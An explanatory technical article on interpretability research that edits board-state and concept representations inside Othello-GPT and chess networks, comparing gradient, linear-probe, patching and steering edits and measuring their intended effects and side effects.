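# Side effects of editing board-state and concept representations in Othello-GPT and chess networks

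## What are these networks, and how are their internal representations edited?

Neural networks that learn board games form internal representations of the game, such as which disc is on which square, which king is in danger, and in some cases which move will come two turns later. Researchers can read these representations while the network runs. They can also edit them by deliberately changing the network's activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer as it computes a move. Board games suit this work because the rules determine what should follow from an edit. For example, if a researcher changes the network's representation of a white disc to black, a short program can list the moves that would be legal if the disc were black, and the researcher can compare that list with the network's output.

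### The games and the networks

An Othello game starts with four discs in the centre of an 8×8 board. Players take turns placing a disc, and a move is legal only if it outflanks the opponent. This means that in at least one of the eight directions along the row, column or diagonals, an unbroken run of enemy discs must start next to the empty square and be followed by a disc of the mover's own colour. Every enemy disc in these runs then changes colour. One disc can therefore decide whether a square some way off is playable. For example, if a row reads empty, white, white, black, Black may play on the empty square. If the white disc next to that square were black, the row would no longer make the move legal, though another line still might.

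Othello-GPT is a small language model whose "words" are the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million games that a program had generated by picking legal moves at random. The training data contained only the order in which the players filled the squares, without disc colours, flips or rules. After training, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a copy trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves, which left out a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

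Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained similar networks on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The networks process a game's written moves ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3...") one character at a time and predict the next character. Because human players try to win, the networks learn some strategy along with the rules. The larger one won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which has an Elo rating of about 1300.

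AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of it, get the board itself as input and need not work it out from a list of moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, write the network as a function:

p, v = f(z)

Here z encodes the current position and usually the seven before it, p is the policy (a probability for each possible next move), and v is the value (the expected result of the game).

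Leela can play with or without search. With search, the engine explores possible continuations using Monte Carlo tree search. It spends more visits on moves that the policy gives a high probability or that lead to positions with a good value, then plays the move with the most visits. Without search, the network runs once and the engine plays the policy's top move. For example, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) tested Leela's policy alone by limiting the search to a single node, and allowed 400 simulations for the full version.

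Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the policy learns to match the share of visits that the search gave each move, while the value learns from the results of finished games. The bare policy is therefore a fast imitation of what a search would have concluded. Researchers have mostly edited this bare policy. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) leave out the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* because they want to know what the network computes by itself. They also use a version that they fine-tuned to take only the current board. Cruz (2025) says in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that this version performs as well as the original. An edit that spoils the bare policy's choice may do less harm to the full engine, which can still find a better move by searching,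 so results for one should not be assumed to hold for the other without a test.

### The residual stream and the probe

Othello-GPT, the chess language models and Leela are all transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. In a simplified form of the equations that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, give for Othello-GPT, one layer does this:

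x(next layer) = x + attention + MLP

The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term (a small feed-forward network) transforms what is already in x. Anything an edit adds to x reaches all later layers.

The networks differ in what a token represents. In Othello-GPT, each token is a move, and researchers read the whole board from the 512 numbers at the latest move. Leela has one token for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can edit the vector for h4 without editing the others. Jenner and colleagues found that information about a move is typically stored on the squares the move involves. Leela's layers also rescale the residual stream after each addition, so a vector added in an early layer has changed by the time it reaches the last one. The version of AlphaZero that McGrath and colleagues studied is a convolutional network with no tokens, but each of its 20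 blocks also adds to the previous block's activations, and researchers can read the activations between blocks.

To find out what a vector represents, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts a fact about the game. The simplest type is linear:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

W is a table of learned weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. An Othello probe chooses among three labels for each square, and the choice of labels affects its accuracy considerably. When Li and colleagues used black, white and empty, linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, and only a two-layer probe got the error below 2%. Nanda and colleagues instead labelled discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. For chess, Karvonen's probes choose among 13 possible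 contents of a square, while McGrath and colleagues trained probes on AlphaZero to predict broader concepts such as king safety or piece mobility.

Researchers who study these representations edit them as well as probing them, because an accurate probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the network uses it. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) illustrates this with a network trained on a variant of Othello in which discs never flip, so every game fills in the same checkerboard and a square's position determines its colour. Probes read that board perfectly, even from a network with random weights, but none of the paper's three editing methods could make the trained network predict the moves for a board with one square's colour changed.

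### Four kinds of edit

**Gradient descent on a probe's output** changes the activations in small steps until the probe reports the board that the researcher wants:

x ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

B′ is the target board, the hypothetical position that the edit is meant to make the network represent. L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, and α is the step size. Li and colleagues apply this update at the latest move, first at a chosen layer and then at every layer above it. They repeat it because attention keeps bringing in information from earlier moves, which still describes the old board, so a change made at one layer is partly undone at the next. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that editing one layer alone already had some effect in Li and colleagues' experiments.

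**Adding a probe direction** replaces the repeated steps with a single addition:

x′ = x + α · d

The vector d comes from the weights of a linear probe, for instance the direction for "this square holds my disc", and α sets the size of the edit. Nanda and colleagues add such a vector at each layer to flip a disc or erase it. Karvonen subtracts the direction for a piece to delete that piece. The formula doesn't account for other squares, so if the directions for c2 and d3 are not perpendicular, editing one square also shifts the probe's reading of the other. Brodjian and colleagues use a variant that avoids this at the edited layer by computing the smallest change that makes the linear probe's entire reading match the target board. This variant does not control how later layers respond to the change.

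**Activation patching** copies activations from a run on one position into a run on another:

x(clean run, square s, layer l) ← x(corrupted run, square s, layer l)

Jenner and colleagues start with a puzzle that Leela solves, make a second version with a small difference, such as an added or missing piece, and run the network on both. They then copy the vector for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run and let the original run continue. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, that vector held information the network needed. They measure the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where a drop of 1 takes a move from 50% to about 27%. Ablation is similar but uses zero in place of the copied value. After a patch, the network holds information about one square from one position and 63 squares from another, so there is no target board that determines which move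 it should play.

**Steering** adds a multiple of a concept vector, a direction associated with something broader than the content of a square:

x′ = x + αv

The arithmetic is the same as for a probe direction, but v has a different origin and a different expected effect. Karvonen builds one skill vector by averaging the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. Sandmann and colleagues find the direction in which Leela's activations would have to move for its favoured moves to score higher or lower on a concept such as king safety. They scale the vector to the typical length of the activations at that layer, so a strength of 0.5 is a sizeable push, half as long as an average activation.

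Subtracting average activations doesn't always produce a useful steering vector. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, describe a small network choosing between two routes at a fork. Its activations at the fork are the same whichever route it takes, so subtracting them gives zero. Any later difference reflects the consequences of the choice and can't be used to control the choice itself. Poupart and colleagues therefore build their vector from gradients of the chosen actions.

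All four edits leave the network's weights unchanged, so the original network returns on the next run once the edit is no longer applied. However, a steering vector that is the same for every input can be added to a layer's bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds at the end of its computation. Karvonen points out that this has the same effect and requires no extra computation. The edit then acts on every token of every game until someone subtracts it, though the network has not been retrained. Gradient edits and patches are not suited to this because the change they make depends on the current position.

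### Intended effects and side effects

Each of these edits needs separate measurements of whether it made the intended change, what else it changed, and whether it made play worse, because one result may not predict the others.

If a researcher deletes a pawn on c2 from a chess model's internal board, the model should stop moving that pawn. It should also treat c2 as empty, so proposing to move a queen from d3 to c2 is an intended effect of the edit, even though the move is illegal on the real board. A side effect is a change that the missing pawn does not explain, such as a knight on the kingside also fading from the representation. The output should therefore be judged against the target board, which is the board without the pawn, because judging it only against the original board would count some intended effects as damage.

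Brodjian and colleagues score an edit's effect on the squares it should change separately from its effect on the whole output. Their Edit Index covers only the squares whose legality should change and runs from −1, where the prediction still matches the old board, to +1, where it matches the new one. Their Edit Fidelity measures the fraction by which the edit reduces total error across the whole output, compared with making no edit. In an Othello variant with a simpler placement rule, their single-layer probe edit reached +0.35 on the index, which varied a good deal between training runs, but reduced the overall error by only 17%. Neither result meets their criteria for success, which are at least +0.4 on the index and a 25% reduction in error.

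Only some of these networks can be tested for whether an edit makes their play worse. Othello-GPT learned from random legal games, where the ideal prediction gives every legal move the same probability, whether it is a brilliant corner capture or a blunder. It was not trained to favor good moves, so the only available test of an edit is whether the moves it predicts are still legal.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes how a recent Leela network scores every pair of squares and then restricts the result to legal moves. A badly disrupted Leela would still play legal moves, but it would play poorly, so researchers measure the damage by move quality instead of legality. Both measures apply to Karvonen's chess models, which can produce illegal moves and can also lose.

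A chess network's strength can be measured with puzzles, which test whether it finds a single winning move, or with games, which test the rest of its play too. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several networks on both. A recent Leela network that played by its policy alone solved 93.5% of the puzzles and had an Elo rating of 2374. An older Leela network that picked moves by their value solved 92.5% and was rated 2168. Because networks one percentage point apart on puzzles can differ by about 200 Elo points in games, an edit that leaves the puzzle score intact may still have weakened the network's play. Elo ratings from different set-ups are also hard to compare. Jenner and colleagues put their Leela policy above 2600 on Lichess, whereas Sandmann and colleagues, with what they describe as the same network, got 2099 in blitz games on that site and 2268 in a tournament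 of their own.

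## When one Othello square is changed inside the network, do the predicted moves follow?

In an Othello-GPT trained on random legal games, the predicted moves usually follow the edit if it is made in the middle layers. Li and colleagues showed this by flipping one disc in the network's internal representation of the board and checking whether the most likely next moves were the legal moves of the altered board. Later researchers got equally low error figures with simpler edits. However, the error count that most of them use is too coarse to distinguish an edit that only half worked from one that worked but damaged something else.

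### The gradient edit, step by step

Li and colleagues' edit depends on a probe with two layers:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

Here x is the residual stream at the latest move, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes the probe nonlinear. The probe's error rate falls from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rises to 4.6% after the eighth. The network therefore builds up its representation of the board over several layers, and an edit in the first few layers would change a representation that is still inaccurate.

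Suppose Li and colleagues want to flip E6 from white to black. At the chosen starting layer, the loss for E6 is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the probe gives to black, so the loss approaches zero as p approaches 1. They change the vector x in several small steps that reduce this loss, then replace the old vector with the new one and let the network compute its next layer.

The edit is repeated at every later layer because attention brings back information about the original board. In one example, C4 was flipped at layer 5, but by layer 6 the probe's reading had returned to the original colour. After further edits, the later layers stopped reversing the flip.

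Edits worked best when they started at layer 4 and so changed five of the eight layers. Starting earlier changes layers that don't yet represent the board reliably. Starting only at the deepest layers changes what the probe reads, but leaves too little computation to work out new moves from the new board. An appendix gives layer 5 as the best starting point for boards that legal play can reach, with an average error of 0.22 when the loss has no penalty for disturbing other squares. The main text reports 0.12 for layer 4, so the exact layer and the second decimal place are somewhat uncertain.

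### Scoring the predicted moves

Li and colleagues tested the edit on two sets of 1,000 cases. Each case has a partial game, a square, and the new state to give that square. Legal play could produce the altered boards in the first set but not those in the second. The second set is a stricter test because no training game can have contained its altered boards.

The researchers score each case by its top-N error. If the target board has N legal moves, they take the network's N most likely moves and add the number of illegal moves among them (false positives) to the number of legal moves missing from them (false negatives).

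For example, in the opening position (letters are rows and numbers are columns), White has discs on D5 and E4, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and Black is to move. The legal moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4. If the target board has a black disc on D5 instead, the legal moves are E3, F4 and F3. C5 and D6 are no longer legal because the only white disc they outflanked was the one on D5. E3 and F4 remain legal because they outflank E4. F3 becomes legal because the diagonal from F3 now runs through a white disc on E4 to a black one on D5.

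Suppose the correct moves are E3, F4 and F3, and an unedited network's three most likely moves are C5, D6 and E3. C5 and D6 are false positives, and F4 and F3 are false negatives, so the error is 4. A network with E3, F4 and F3 as its top three would have an error of 0. These moves are invented to show how the scoring works.

The list of most likely moves is always as long as the list of legal moves, so each wrong move adds two errors, a false positive and a false negative. Li and colleagues' average error of 0.12 on reachable boards therefore means about 60 wrong moves in 1,000 cases, so at least 94% of cases had no error. On unreachable boards, which cannot occur in a real game, the average was 0.06, or about 30 wrong moves in 1,000 cases. Without an edit, the averages were 2.68 on reachable boards and 2.59 on unreachable ones. The low error on unreachable boards after editing is good evidence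 that the network works out legal moves from its represented board, because it cannot have memorised the answers.

The error figures without an edit are less informative than they look. An ideal network gives all four opening moves the same probability, so tiny differences decide which three it ranks highest. If those three are E3, F4 and C5, the error in the example is 2 instead of 4, although the network is practically the same. When an edit makes just one more move legal, the unedited network also usually has an error of 2. This helps explain why the average error without an edit is above 2.5 even though the benchmark's edits change the legality of only 2.12 squares on average.

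Li and colleagues also measured F1, a standard score that combines false positives and false negatives. When the list of predictions has N moves, it reduces to:

F1 = 1 − E/(2N)

E is the top-N error. In the example, an error of 4 with three legal moves gives an F1 of 1/3. F1 adjusts the error for the number of legal moves but adds no other information. The third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the network's probabilities with an equal split over the legal moves of the target board. It is zero only when the two match exactly. Li and colleagues plotted F1 and KL divergence against the starting layer and found trends similar to that of the error count.

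### Different failures with the same score

The top-N error combines two kinds of mistake, incomplete edits and side effects. In the opening example, suppose the edited network's top three moves are E3, F4 and C5. The edit has removed D6 as intended, but it hasn't removed C5 or added F3. Now suppose the top three are F3, E3 and H8. The edit has made all the intended changes, but as a side effect it has also replaced F4, which should have stayed, with H8, an illegal corner move. Both cases have an error of 2 and an F1 of 2/3.

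The error also ignores how the probability is divided among the top N moves. If the edited network gives 48% each to E3 and F4, 2% to F3 and less to every other square, its error is 0, even though F3 should be as likely as the other two. Baldwin (2024) notes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* that after Neel Nanda's first edits of this network, newly legal moves had much lower probabilities than moves that were already legal. The KL divergence would detect this uneven split, but it would combine it with any probability given to illegal moves in a single number.

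A recent variation on the score has some of the same limits. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) counts a move as predicted if its probability is above 1%. The numbers of false positives and false negatives can now differ, but the paper still reports only their sum, and F3 would still count as predicted at 2%. Lee and colleagues got almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once, but they tried every combination of ten edit strengths on each test position. Their result shows that some strength works for each position, but not that one chosen in advance would work reliably.

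The closest thing to separate scores comes from Brodjian and colleagues, who trained their own Othello networks and edited each game after 20 moves. The formula for their Edit Index is:

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

d_old and d_new are the distances from the network's prediction to the correct predictions for the original and target boards, respectively, measured only on squares whose legality should change. In standard Othello, the index comparing them was −0.93 without an edit and +0.83 after a gradient edit like the one Li and colleagues used. Edit Fidelity was 0.72, so the error across the whole output fell by 72%.

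The gap between these two results suggests that some of the remaining error lies elsewhere on the board. In a single case with an index of +0.83, the error on the squares that should change would be about a tenth of its original size, so the total error would fall by about 90% if the rest of the output were perfect. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the averages mix easy and hard cases. The error elsewhere may come from wrong probabilities on moves that stay legal rather than from illegal moves on unrelated squares. When four legal moves become three, for example, each remaining move should rise from 25% to 33%, and a network that doesn't make this adjustment loses fidelity. None of these papers' main results include a separate score for squares whose legality should not change.

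### Linear edits

Li and colleagues needed gradient descent because their accurate probe was nonlinear. A linear probe is accurate if its labels are "mine" and "theirs", because the network predicts moves for both players, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next. Nanda used such a probe for his first edit in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He reversed the component of the residual stream along the probe's direction for one square after layer 4, and made no edits in later layers. He called this the weakest part of his investigation because he had only tried it on individual examples and it needed tuning.

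Nanda and colleagues then tested their version, which adds a probe direction at every layer, on 1,000 cases, using Li and colleagues' scoring. To turn a white disc on D5 black when Black is to move, they add the "mine" direction for D5. When White is to move, they add the opponent's direction instead. To erase a disc, they add the "empty" direction. The edited board then contradicts the list of moves, which still includes the square where a player placed the disc, and no training game contains such a contradiction.

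| Edit | Change to the board | Average top-N error | Error without the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (Li and colleagues) | Flip a disc, reachable board | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Gradient (Li and colleagues) | Flip a disc, unreachable board | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | Flip a disc | 0.10 | 2.723 |
| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | Erase a disc | 0.02 | 2.73 |
| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | Edit after move 30 | 0.112 | 1.988 |
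| Linear, "flipped" direction (Nanda and colleagues) | Undo a flip from the latest move | 0.486 | 1.686 |

The linear edit is about as accurate as the gradient edit for flipping a disc, and more accurate for erasing one, where the gradient edit had an average error of 0.11.

The last row of the table covers the "flipped" direction, which Nanda and colleagues found represents whether the latest move flipped a disc. They subtracted this direction for one flipped disc to see whether the network would predict moves as if the disc had kept its old colour. This removed about 71% of the error, compared with 96% when they flipped a disc with the "mine" or opponent's direction. The record of recent flips therefore affects the predicted moves, but editing it is a less reliable way to change the board.

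Nanda and colleagues found that their edit failed if they applied it to too few layers. They suggest that information from before the edit may persist in the residual stream, or that later layers may partly repair the change. But editing one layer can be enough if it is the right one. Baldwin flipped two discs at once by editing only layer 4, and in his example the legal moves of the new board all had about the same probability. Brodjian and colleagues tested a linear edit to a single layer on 1,000 cases. It reached an index of +0.82 and a fidelity of 0.70, almost the same as their gradient edit. They chose the layer and strength that gave the best results.

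### Where the edits fail

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time to find that place. They started from a position where the player could make either of two moves and ran the network on both continuations. At one layer, they then changed the second continuation's activations so that a linear probe would decode the first continuation's board. A successful edit should make the network's output resemble its output for the first continuation.

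Hazineh and colleagues measured the resemblance with the cosine similarity of the logits, the network's scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. A similarity of 1 means the two sets of scores have the same pattern. The two continuations already have many legal moves in common, so they compared the similarity after the edit with the similarity before it, averaged over 50 games. They didn't count wrong moves, so their results cannot go into the table above. Their edit also usually changes several squares, since the two moves fill different squares and may flip different discs.

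The edit worked best in the middle layers. It had no effect on the predicted moves in the last two layers, even though the linear probe still read the board there with 99.5% accuracy. This is probably because the network has already used the board to compute its moves by then.

Two other sets of experiments point to the same layers. Baldwin replaced the whole vector at one layer with activations calculated from the board of a different game. Across roughly 28,000 such edits, the network gave illegal moves the least probability when the replacement was at layer 4 or 5. After earlier replacements, the network mostly returned to the board of the real game, while later ones overwrote calculations it needed to find legal moves. Brodjian and colleagues' single-layer edits also worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 onward.

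A network can also be too shallow for board edits to work. Hazineh and colleagues trained a network with one layer and one attention head that still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read most of the board from one-layer networks, but editing this internal board did not change the predicted moves as it should have. A network with four layers and one attention head behaved much like the full network with eight layers and eight heads.

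The evidence is mixed on whether edits work less well late in the game. Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits worked better early on, and they suggest that the network may later rely on statistical shortcuts instead of the board. Nanda and colleagues found some support for this. From about move 30, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. But their edits still worked after move 30, with an error of 0.112. The results could conflict because Nanda and colleagues edited every layer while Hazineh and colleagues edited only one, or because the two groups measured success differently.

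Late positions are also harder for the unedited network. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability it puts on illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Some of the error after a late edit may therefore be the network's ordinary error. To measure how much, researchers would also have to score the unedited network against the real board, because the usual comparison scores it only against the target board.

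Much less is known about networks trained on human games. Li and colleagues trained one on about 140,000 championship games. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe misread 9.4% of squares. The benchmark errors appear to come only from the network trained on random games. For the championship network, Li and colleagues mapped which discs affect a predicted move by using the edit to change each disc in turn and recording how far the move's probability fell. The discs that mattered in the network trained on random games were almost always the ones that made the move legal, but many other discs also mattered in the championship network. The edits changed the championship network's predictions, but the maps do not show how often the new predictions were right.

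There is also reason to doubt that a board edit would work as cleanly in that network. Cao and colleagues describe an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who found that a network trained on championship games can predict a move after one sequence but not after another that leads to the same board. If the predictions depend on the sequence of moves as well as the board, editing the board alone may not produce the right predictions.

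This weakness may come from the much smaller size of the championship dataset rather than from human play. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on both types of game. All seven had error rates below 0.1% with the full set of random games, and between 3.3% and 13.7% with the full championship set. But GPT-2 trained from scratch on only 200,000 random games had an error rate of 13.6%, higher than its 5.6% after training on the smaller championship set. A fair test of whether human games make a network harder to edit would therefore need two training sets of similar size. It would also need a different score, because a network trained on expert games should give poor legal moves a low probability, and the top-N error could count that as a mistake even after a perfect edit.

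Whether an edit works also depends on the rules of the game. In standard Othello, all of the editing methods that Brodjian and colleagues tried worked on both reachable and unreachable boards. When they let players place a disc next to any of their own, but kept the flipping of discs, the gradient edit no longer worked (index −0.06). Overwriting the vector at one layer with the output of a separate small network, which they had trained to produce activations from a board, was more successful (+0.66), with better results on reachable boards (+0.78) than on unreachable ones (+0.61).

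## Does changing one Othello square disturb the rest of the represented board?

Editing one square can change how others are represented, because all 64 share the same 512 numbers in the residual stream. The predicted moves won't always show this. If a disc on another square doesn't affect which moves are legal, its represented colour can change without adding any error to Li and colleagues' benchmark. Researchers have to read the whole represented board after the edit to find such side effects.

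### A penalty for disturbing other squares

In an appendix, Li and colleagues ask whether an edit will flip discs that it should leave alone. They consider this possible and try to prevent it by adding a second term to the loss that their gradient edit reduces:

L = Σ(edited squares) CE(p_s(x), B′_s) + β · Σ(all other squares) CE(p_s(x), B_s)

CE is the cross-entropy, the same −ln(p) loss as in the basic edit. The first term is the loss for the edited square, and the second term rises if the reading of any other square moves away from its real state. β sets the weight of the second term, so with β = 0 the edit ignores the other 63 squares.

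They tried ten values of the penalty weight β on boards that legal play can reach, starting the edit at layer 5. The average top-N error was 0.22 without the penalty, 0.31 at β = 0.1, 0.77 at 0.2, 0.19 at 0.3 and 0.51 at 0.4. For larger values it stayed between 0.42 and 0.65. They concluded that the penalty "does not clearly help". The only improvement, from 0.22 to 0.19, means about 15 fewer wrong moves in 1,000 cases, and the next lower setting, β = 0.2, gave the worst result. The nine settings with a penalty average 0.48, more than double the error without one.

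These figures count wrong moves, not flipped discs, so they don't show whether the edit disturbs the rest of the represented board. The plain edit may rarely flip other discs, leaving the penalty little to correct. Or the penalty may protect the other squares but weaken the edit, because 63 squares are weighed against one, with a combined weight of 6.3 even at β = 0.1. Counting the squares whose reading changed at each value of β would distinguish these explanations.

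### Repairs by later layers

In Li and colleagues' example, the next layer reversed the edit to C4. The same process should also reverse accidental flips of other discs, because the earlier moves determine the real state of those discs just as they determine C4's.

Repeating the edit at every layer keeps later layers from restoring the target square's original state, but each repetition also renews any unintended changes to other squares. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers that learn several versions of the game, edits at all layers and warns that this gives the strongest steering but "may over-intervene". It leaves open how much later layers compensate for an edit made at only one layer. Counting the squares each method wrongly changes would show whether the stronger steering justifies its side effects.

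### Why linear edits spill over

With a linear probe, simple algebra gives the size of the spillover. Suppose the probe scores square s by the dot product w_s · x and square j by w_j · x. Adding a times w_s to the residual stream changes the score for j as well:

w_j · (x + a w_s) = w_j · x + a (w_j · w_s)

Editing square s leaves the score for square j unchanged only if the two squares' directions are perpendicular. If both direction vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.3, an edit of size a = 2 along the direction for s raises the score for s by 2 and the score for j by 0.6.

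That doesn't necessarily flip the disc on j. Suppose positive scores mean black, negative scores mean white, and both squares start at −1. The edit moves s to +1, as intended, and j to −0.4, which is still white but less certain. Doubling the edit's strength to 4 moves j to +0.2, so it turns black too. A list of each square's most likely label may therefore not show a spillover until the edit is stronger.

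To avoid this, the edit has to include a correction for j. Let the rows of a matrix W be the probe directions, and let d list the wanted change in each score. The smallest edit that makes exactly those changes is:

δ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹d

WWᵀ contains the dot products between all the directions, and its inverse determines how much of each direction to add or subtract. In the example, the wanted changes are 2 for s and 0 for j, and the formula gives:

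δ ≈ 2.198 w_s − 0.659 w_j

The score for s then rises by 2.198 − 0.3 × 0.659 = 2, and the score for j changes by 0.3 × 2.198 − 0.659 = 0. The corrected edit has a length of about 2.10 instead of 2, so leaving j unchanged requires only a slightly larger edit here. The edit must be larger when the directions are closer together, with a length of about 4.59 at a cosine of 0.9.

The inverse exists only if no row of W is a linear combination of the others. An Othello probe has 192 rows, three for each square. Lee and colleagues point out that adding the same number to all three of a square's scores leaves its probabilities unchanged, so two score differences per square are enough. The resulting 128 rows fit easily into 512 dimensions. Brodjian and colleagues' single-layer probe edit follows the same principle.

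Even a perfect result from this formula doesn't prove that the edit changed nothing else the network uses. Suppose the network also relies on a direction u that no probe covers, with a cosine of 0.3 to w_s and 0 to w_j. The plain edit shifts the score along u by 0.6, and the corrected edit shifts it by 0.66, so the correction protects j but disturbs u slightly more. A board probe could miss the record of recent flips that Nanda and colleagues found, for example. The formula's guarantee also holds only at the edited layer.

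### Neighbouring squares

Baldwin found such a spillover in a network trained on five million random games. The edit flipped the corner disc on A1 from white to black, which should not have affected any legal move. But the probe showed that B2, the diagonal neighbour, had also turned black, and the network wrongly gave B4 a low probability. That prediction was correct for the board the network now represented, so the fault lay in the edit rather than in how the network worked out its moves.

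Baldwin thinks that more careful tuning would probably fix this example, but that making separate edits to ten or more squares at once is infeasible. Lee and colleagues' combined edits succeeded, but they tuned the strength of the edits to each position.

It is no coincidence that the affected square was next to A1. Baldwin compared the probe directions for every pair of squares and found that adjacent squares had more similar directions than distant ones. The direction for D3, for instance, overlapped with those of its neighbours and of squares on its diagonals. Li and colleagues had already seen traces of the board's grid in their probes' weights. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a clearer grid in Nanda and colleagues' linear probes. In a two-dimensional projection, the directions for neighbouring squares lie side by side, and the rows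 and columns form rough lines.

This overlap may arise because the network itself uses similar directions for neighbouring squares, or because the probe learned to use B2 to predict A1, since the two are often correlated in the training games. Baldwin mentions both explanations without deciding between them.

Lee and colleagues found some evidence that the network's representations of different squares overlap. They trained a probe that learns one vector for each square, then trained a control on boards from the same games, with random vectors in place of the network's activations. The distance between squares, in rows and columns, explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were for the real network and 24% for the control. When the boards had randomly chosen colours, distance explained only 3%. Patterns in the games therefore produce some of the overlap, but the network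 seems to add to it. Ordinary edits add different directions from these square vectors, though Lee and colleagues could largely reconstruct those directions from their probe.

An edit might also miss a second copy of a square's state. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for one after the sixth layer. They trained a linear probe for each square, removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the accuracy of random guessing among three labels, so there appears to be no second linear copy at that layer. The test doesn't rule out a nonlinear copy, and the vectors at earlier moves still hold information about the real game.

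### Replacing the whole board

Baldwin tried the whole-board replacements to avoid these spillovers. The method starts with a target log probability for every label on every square, based on average values from other positions. It then multiplies these targets by the pseudo-inverse of the probe's matrix to get the replacement vector. The pseudo-inverse is a generalisation of the inverse that works even when some rows depend on others.

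Replacing the vector is much more drastic than adding δ, which changes only what is needed and keeps the rest. The new vector contains only what the board probe can describe, so the edit may delete anything else the network has already computed. Baldwin expected this to make the output incoherent.

In an example with ten moves, the network still clearly separated the new board's legal moves from the illegal ones, although the probabilities were not quite right. The middle layers therefore seem to need little beyond the board to find legal moves. The board reading became noisier in later layers, probably because attention kept bringing in information from the real game. In the larger test across layers, Baldwin measured the probability of illegal moves, not the number of squares that drifted from the target.

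### Editing the turn and the player type

Some edits should change many squares. Changing the turn, for instance, should swap "mine" and "theirs" on every disc. Baldwin trained a probe that identified the next player with over 99% accuracy, then added its "black to play" direction after layer 1 in a position where White was to move. Over the next few layers, the network rebuilt its board for the other player, but got some squares wrong. It predicted nearly all the right moves for Black, but gave two wrong moves just as much probability. These edits worked especially poorly in the first several moves of a game, and edits in later layers had to be stronger to work.

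The feature hardest to separate from the board was "player type", which Baldwin invented. A second network was trained on games in which the program favoured one corner, choosing the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. A probe on this network identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. But a probe on the original network, whose training games had no such bias, reached 93%, because the position of the discs usually reveals the corner.

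When Baldwin added the direction for a different corner, the edit immediately and badly disrupted the network's representation of the board. The following layers gradually restored the real board, and the network returned to its usual predictions. Repeating the edit at several layers sometimes changed the most likely move, but the original top move remained more likely than the other legal moves. A stronger edit gave all moves, legal or illegal, similar probabilities.

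Board edits in the same network did not cause comparable side effects. In one example, Baldwin flipped a disc on C2 and the preference for the top-left corner remained. The dot product between two directions is the same whichever one the researcher adds, but the side effects probably differ because the player-type direction overlaps slightly with the directions for a great many squares. A push large enough to change the player type would then disturb much of the board, while a push that flips one disc would barely affect the player type.

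### The neurons that use the board

How much a spillover matters depends on how later layers use the affected squares. Singh and colleagues studied this by fitting decision trees that predict each neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the position, such as whether D1 holds an opponent's disc. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer, a tree with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in activation.

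Neurons that help find legal moves are most common in the sixth and seventh layers. Many respond to a particular line of discs that makes a particular move legal. This fits the finding that board edits work best after layers 4 and 5, just before these neurons use the board representation.

Some of the network's rules are only approximate. Singh and colleagues describe a second-layer neuron that other researchers had found earlier. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". Its response doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other neurons must then outweigh it.

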